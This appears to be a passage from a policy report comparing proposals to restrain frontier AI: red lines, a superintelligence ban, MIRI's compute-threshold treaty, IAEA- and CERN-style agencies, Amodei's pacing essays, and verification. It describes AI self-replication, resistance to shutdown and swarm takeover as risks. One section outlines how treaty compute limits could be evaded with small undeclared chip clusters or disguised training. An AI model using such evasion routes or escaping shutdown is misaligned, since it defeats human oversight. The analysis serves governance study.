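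Even with more trust, an incident channel operates only after something has gone wrong. It can stop a small accident from becoming a war, but it cannot prevent a first accident that nobody survives. In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be a start, but neither government has yet offered to hold back a model that fails the tests.

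## Proposed treaties, bans and international agencies

No international agreement outside the European Union obliges anyone to hold back a dangerous AI system. Campaigners, researchers and company heads have proposed several that would, ranging from a short list of banned uses to a worldwide halt lasting decades.

### Red lines and a conditional ban

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would prohibit outright. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety launched it in September 2025. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Gary Marcus, who doubts that AGI is near.

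The organisers want scientists and diplomats to negotiate the specific red lines, and they give examples without endorsing any. Some would prohibit certain uses of AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others would limit what systems can do, by barring developers from building one that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, or one that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of it.

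The organisers wrote about losing meaningful human control, which comes before extinction in most of the scenarios. They chose not to centre the call on extinction because that would have put off most of the heads of state they hoped to recruit.

The examples on behaviour would be hard to enforce as written. A developer can show that its staff can switch off a model in its own data centre, but it is harder to show that the model would never copy itself elsewhere first. The rule on self-improvement has an exception that could make it ineffective, since a company that deliberately uses its models to build better ones has authorised the improvement.

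The timetable has also slipped. The organisers suggested that states endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but the summit's declaration supported only voluntary measures. For the end of the year, they suggested a UN resolution inviting treaty negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments to start them. Either would be much less than the working agreement called for by the same date.

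A month after the red lines call, a second group asked for a ban on superintelligence itself. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, wants the ban to last until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures.

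These conditions reverse the usual burden of proof, because developers would have to persuade scientists that superintelligence is safe before the ban could be lifted. That would be difficult, since about half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The statement does not specify how large a majority counts as a consensus, or who would measure it.

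A ban on superintelligence also has to take effect at some earlier stage of development, because developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The signatories did not specify which stage.

### A treaty that limits computing power

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Aaron Scher and three colleagues, who wrote the draft, would have preferred to limit what models can do. Because nobody can forecast that, the draft would instead limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers use in training.

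| Operations used to train a model | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the plan in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

MIRI's proposal would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using the models they already have, but nobody could train an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk only above 10²⁵, ten times the level of MIRI's ban.

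The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each has a veto. A technical body could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless the council agreed. Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that built superintelligence anyway, and could escalate to "other means at their disposal", which could presumably include sabotage or force. The halt might last for decades. One condition for ending it could be that safety researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of this kind.

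A limit on computing does little good if researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. If a capability takes C₀ operations today, then after n years it takes

$$C_n = \frac{C_0}{3^n}$$

A capability that needs 10²⁵ operations now would need fewer than the ban's limit of 10²⁴ in about two years, and fewer than the reporting limit of 10²² in a little over six. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

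For this reason the draft also bans research towards superintelligence and restricts training above 10²² operations to a list of approved methods. These controls are the draft's most intrusive part and probably its least reliable. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. However, research is harder to verify than chips, which inspectors can count. If enough research continued in secret, officials would have to keep lowering the limits until they covered computers that ordinary people own.

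Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft treaty that nobody had yet trained a dangerous system. They accept that once a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Ten months later, Dario Amodei wrote that AI across the industry was starting to build its own successors. If he is right, a treaty signed now might need the more invasive controls their draft was meant to avoid.

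### Agencies modelled on the IAEA and CERN

Most of these plans need somebody to check that countries comply, and the usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need a similar agency. It would cover only projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect them, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how companies deployed the results. The organisers of the red lines call want a narrower agency that would write standard auditing methods and verify compliance, while national governments would issue licences and punish violations.

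The IAEA cannot punish violations itself. It reports them to its member states and to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China are among the five permanent members that can veto any response. An AI agency with the same powers could embarrass but not stop these two countries, which build most frontier models.

Some proposals for developing AI jointly are modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded in the 1950s. In the strictest version, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, member states would develop advanced AI in one secure laboratory, share the benefits, and prohibit all other advanced AI development. In milder versions, governments would fund a joint laboratory for safety research and let companies continue developing advanced AI.

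A single international laboratory would end the race among its members, but it would still be trying to build the dangerous system. MIRI objects that nobody, including an international staff, knows how to give advanced AI the right goals. Its draft treaty presents a globally monitored project as a possible step at the end of a halt. CERN is a loose precedent, since it never had a monopoly on particle physics and publishes its results, whereas a laboratory with the world's only advanced AI would have to guard its models from theft.

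### Slowing down without stopping

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the strongest model, for at least six months. The leading companies did not pause. Later that year, in *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that test results, rather than a fixed date, should trigger a pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would resume once they had studied the problem and put adequate safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett considered voluntary versions and one that governments would require by law.

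By July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI developers had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that automated research might accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request but would have gone somewhat further.

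In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September and asked companies to slow down. He thinks the 2023 call made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

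Under his plan, each company first gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and finally democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on safety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei turned these ideas into principles for a law. The most original, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would require a company that has trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, though the company could use the model for safety work straight away. Regulators could also block models that crossed certain capability thresholds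 without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei gives no values for the thresholds. Anthropic will try a waiting period of only 14 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

The wait would give people time to study a new model before relying on it. The previous model could still help with research in the meantime, so the wait may slow progress less than its length suggests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes a more basic criticism, calling the standards Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". He complains that Anthropic encourages everyone else to race by racing to build superintelligence itself.

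| Proposal | Date | What would trigger it | What it would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | September 2025 | A prohibited use or behaviour | Governments ban it and enforce the ban |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Nothing further; the ban would start now | Nobody develops superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| MIRI's draft treaty | November 2025 | 10²² operations for approval, 10²⁴ for a ban | Limits on training and research, with inspections |
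| IAEA model, OpenAI's version | May 2023 | A level of capability or computing power | Projects accept inspections, audits and limits on deployment |
| CERN model, strictest version | 2023 | Any development of advanced AI | Members stop their own projects and share one laboratory |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 2026 | None | The US government helps to develop the means of slowing down |
| Amodei's essays | September and November 2026 | A large rise in capability, or a capability threshold | Outside evaluators, waiting periods and powers to block models |

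### What inspectors could count and what they could miss

MIRI's draft treaty has the most detailed plan for checking compliance. Within 120 days, each country would hand over a register of every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where possible, serial numbers. Countries would gather these chips in declared buildings open to inspectors, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

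Officials would then have to check whether the register was complete. New chips are easier to track, because a handful of factories make them and most of the production is in Taiwan. Taiwan has not joined the nuclear treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States, and it could accept similar inspections for chips. To find chips already sold, governments would compare sales records, electricity use and satellite images, encourage employees to report hidden sites, and demand inspections of suspicious ones. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are.

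After finding a chip, inspectors would still have to determine whether it was training a new model or running an existing one. For a training run between the two limits, the developer would submit all its code and data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the run used only approved methods. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Devices built into chips might eventually do some of this automatically, but they are at an early stage, so inspectors would need continuous physical access at first.

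A cheat could try to keep each group of chips below the size that countries must declare. Sixteen H100s perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. But a hundred such groups, which would cost roughly $50 million, could reach 10²⁴ in a week at full speed. The draft forbids connecting them, and slow links between sites would slow them considerably. Still, the chips at each site would draw only about 11 kilowatts, probably too little to attract attention. A government could also build a secret facility or disguise training as ordinary use.

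Inspections do not stop a country that openly breaks the treaty. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in under three hours at full speed, long before any government could respond. A run a hundred times larger would still take less than two weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips makes such a breakout faster. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the AI they use today.

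### Where the nuclear comparison fits and fails

Chips, like nuclear material, are specialised, expensive and available from only a small number of suppliers, which helps inspectors. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so large-scale inspection is possible. Rivals have also accepted numerical limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons underground. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members that give up the bomb keep access to civilian nuclear power. MIRI similarly proposes to let members keep today's AI and to allow exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

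The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once someone has trained a model, because the model is a file that people can copy. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above MIRI's 10²⁴ limit. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, and inspectors cannot recover those copies. The computing needed for a given AI capability has also been falling to a third every year, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb has not fallen at that rate.

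The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections have also failed at times. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining the treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world survived these failures, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it would not survive a similar failure of an AI treaty. MIRI's proposed treaty would therefore have to work better than the nuclear treaty it copies.

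Governments wrote the nuclear treaty after seeing the destruction of Hiroshima. The international protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people is a closer precedent for a ban in advance, but it covers only their use and transfer and does not stop anyone from building or testing them. The landmine ban, which the red lines organisers cite, is a less helpful example. A coalition of smaller countries agreed to it without the largest military powers, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the developers it was meant to restrain.

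### Rivals who might not stop

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the main objection to a slowdown, which is that any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Whether AI is like this depends on how dangerous the players think it is. Suppose two countries have agreed to slow down and one considers cheating. Let A be the value of the lead it would gain, C the loss it would suffer in a catastrophe, and r the extra chance of catastrophe if it cheats. Cheating is worthwhile only if

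$$A > r \times C$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lead in AI is worth 5 to a government and a catastrophe would be a loss of 100. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe, r, at 1% expects to lose 1 by cheating and gain 5, so it cheats. A government that puts r at 10% expects to lose 10 and gain 5, so it prefers to keep the agreement as long as the other side does. Inspections can reassure the second government that the other side is complying, but they have to catch the first government cheating. This is why people who disagree about the danger also disagree about whether a treaty could last.

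The US government currently opposes a general slowdown in AI development, but it has restricted particular models that worried it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Yet earlier in 2026, according to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. According to Amodei, a White House accord with AI companies also recommends measures similar to his plan for outside evaluators.

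China is suspicious for a different reason. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips away from China while also seeking coordination with it. Anthropic has argued that democracies should secure a commanding lead by 2028, partly through tighter controls on computing. A lead would let American companies slow down without falling behind, but it also makes a slowdown look to China like part of a plan to keep it behind. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

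MIRI admits that neither the US nor China was worried enough in 2025 to accept its proposed treaty, and it suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building. The planned US–China channel for reporting AI incidents could be a first step of that kind, since it would not require either side to slow down.

### Concentrated power, lost benefits and doubtful evidence

A strict treaty would concentrate a great deal of power. Under MIRI's draft, two governments could each block any large training run in the world, and officials would monitor researchers who had committed no crime. A joint laboratory with a monopoly would concentrate power even more. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would be in charge of it. That argument should appeal most to readers who expect superintelligence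 to obey its makers. MIRI thinks it would probably obey nobody, so its case for accepting these powers depends mainly on the risk of extinction.

A long halt would also delay treatments for people who are now ill, and the moral harm would grow the longer it lasted. Exceptions for medical technology would preserve some of the benefits, but not those that depend on more capable general models. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A 90-day wait would delay treatments far less than a halt of decades, but it would also give safety researchers far less time.

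In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn against drastic rules, and their warning applies most strongly to a treaty like the one MIRI proposes. MIRI replies that no other industry would tolerate a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller. But engineers calculate the risk of a reactor accident from tests and failure records, while the 10% for AI comes from people's judgment, so the comparison is persuasive only to someone who already takes that judgment seriously.

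In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, recommend "low-regret" preparations that would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated. The request in the July letter is similar, since a government can develop the means to slow AI without using them. Such preparation is easier to justify than a ban when the evidence is weak, but it still carries some danger, because a worldwide register of chips would also help a government that wanted to control AI for its own ends.

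### What researchers want

Researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% preferred faster progress, 29% the current pace and 34% slower progress. When AI Impacts asked this question in 2023, it told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Under that assumption, slowing down would not mean falling behind a rival, which is the main objection to slowing in practice.

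AI researchers have been more united in trusting international bodies. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers. It found high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries and Chinese technology companies. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to create an international agency, but the result is old and concerns institutions in general, and researchers who trust the United Nations could still object to inspectors reading their code.

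The October 2026 Cybernews poll suggests more support for slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, which more than half of its 103 respondents wanted. Even with a random sample, a result near 50% from so few people could be wrong by about ten percentage points in either direction. The respondents also answered soon after the September warnings.

None of these results shows whether researchers would accept a limit on computing or a ban on some of their own research. The even split in the AI Impacts survey may understate current support for a slowdown. In December 2024, 63% wanted progress to continue at its existing pace or more slowly. If AI development has since accelerated as much as Amodei believes, people who were content with the 2024 pace would now have to support a slowdown to return to it.
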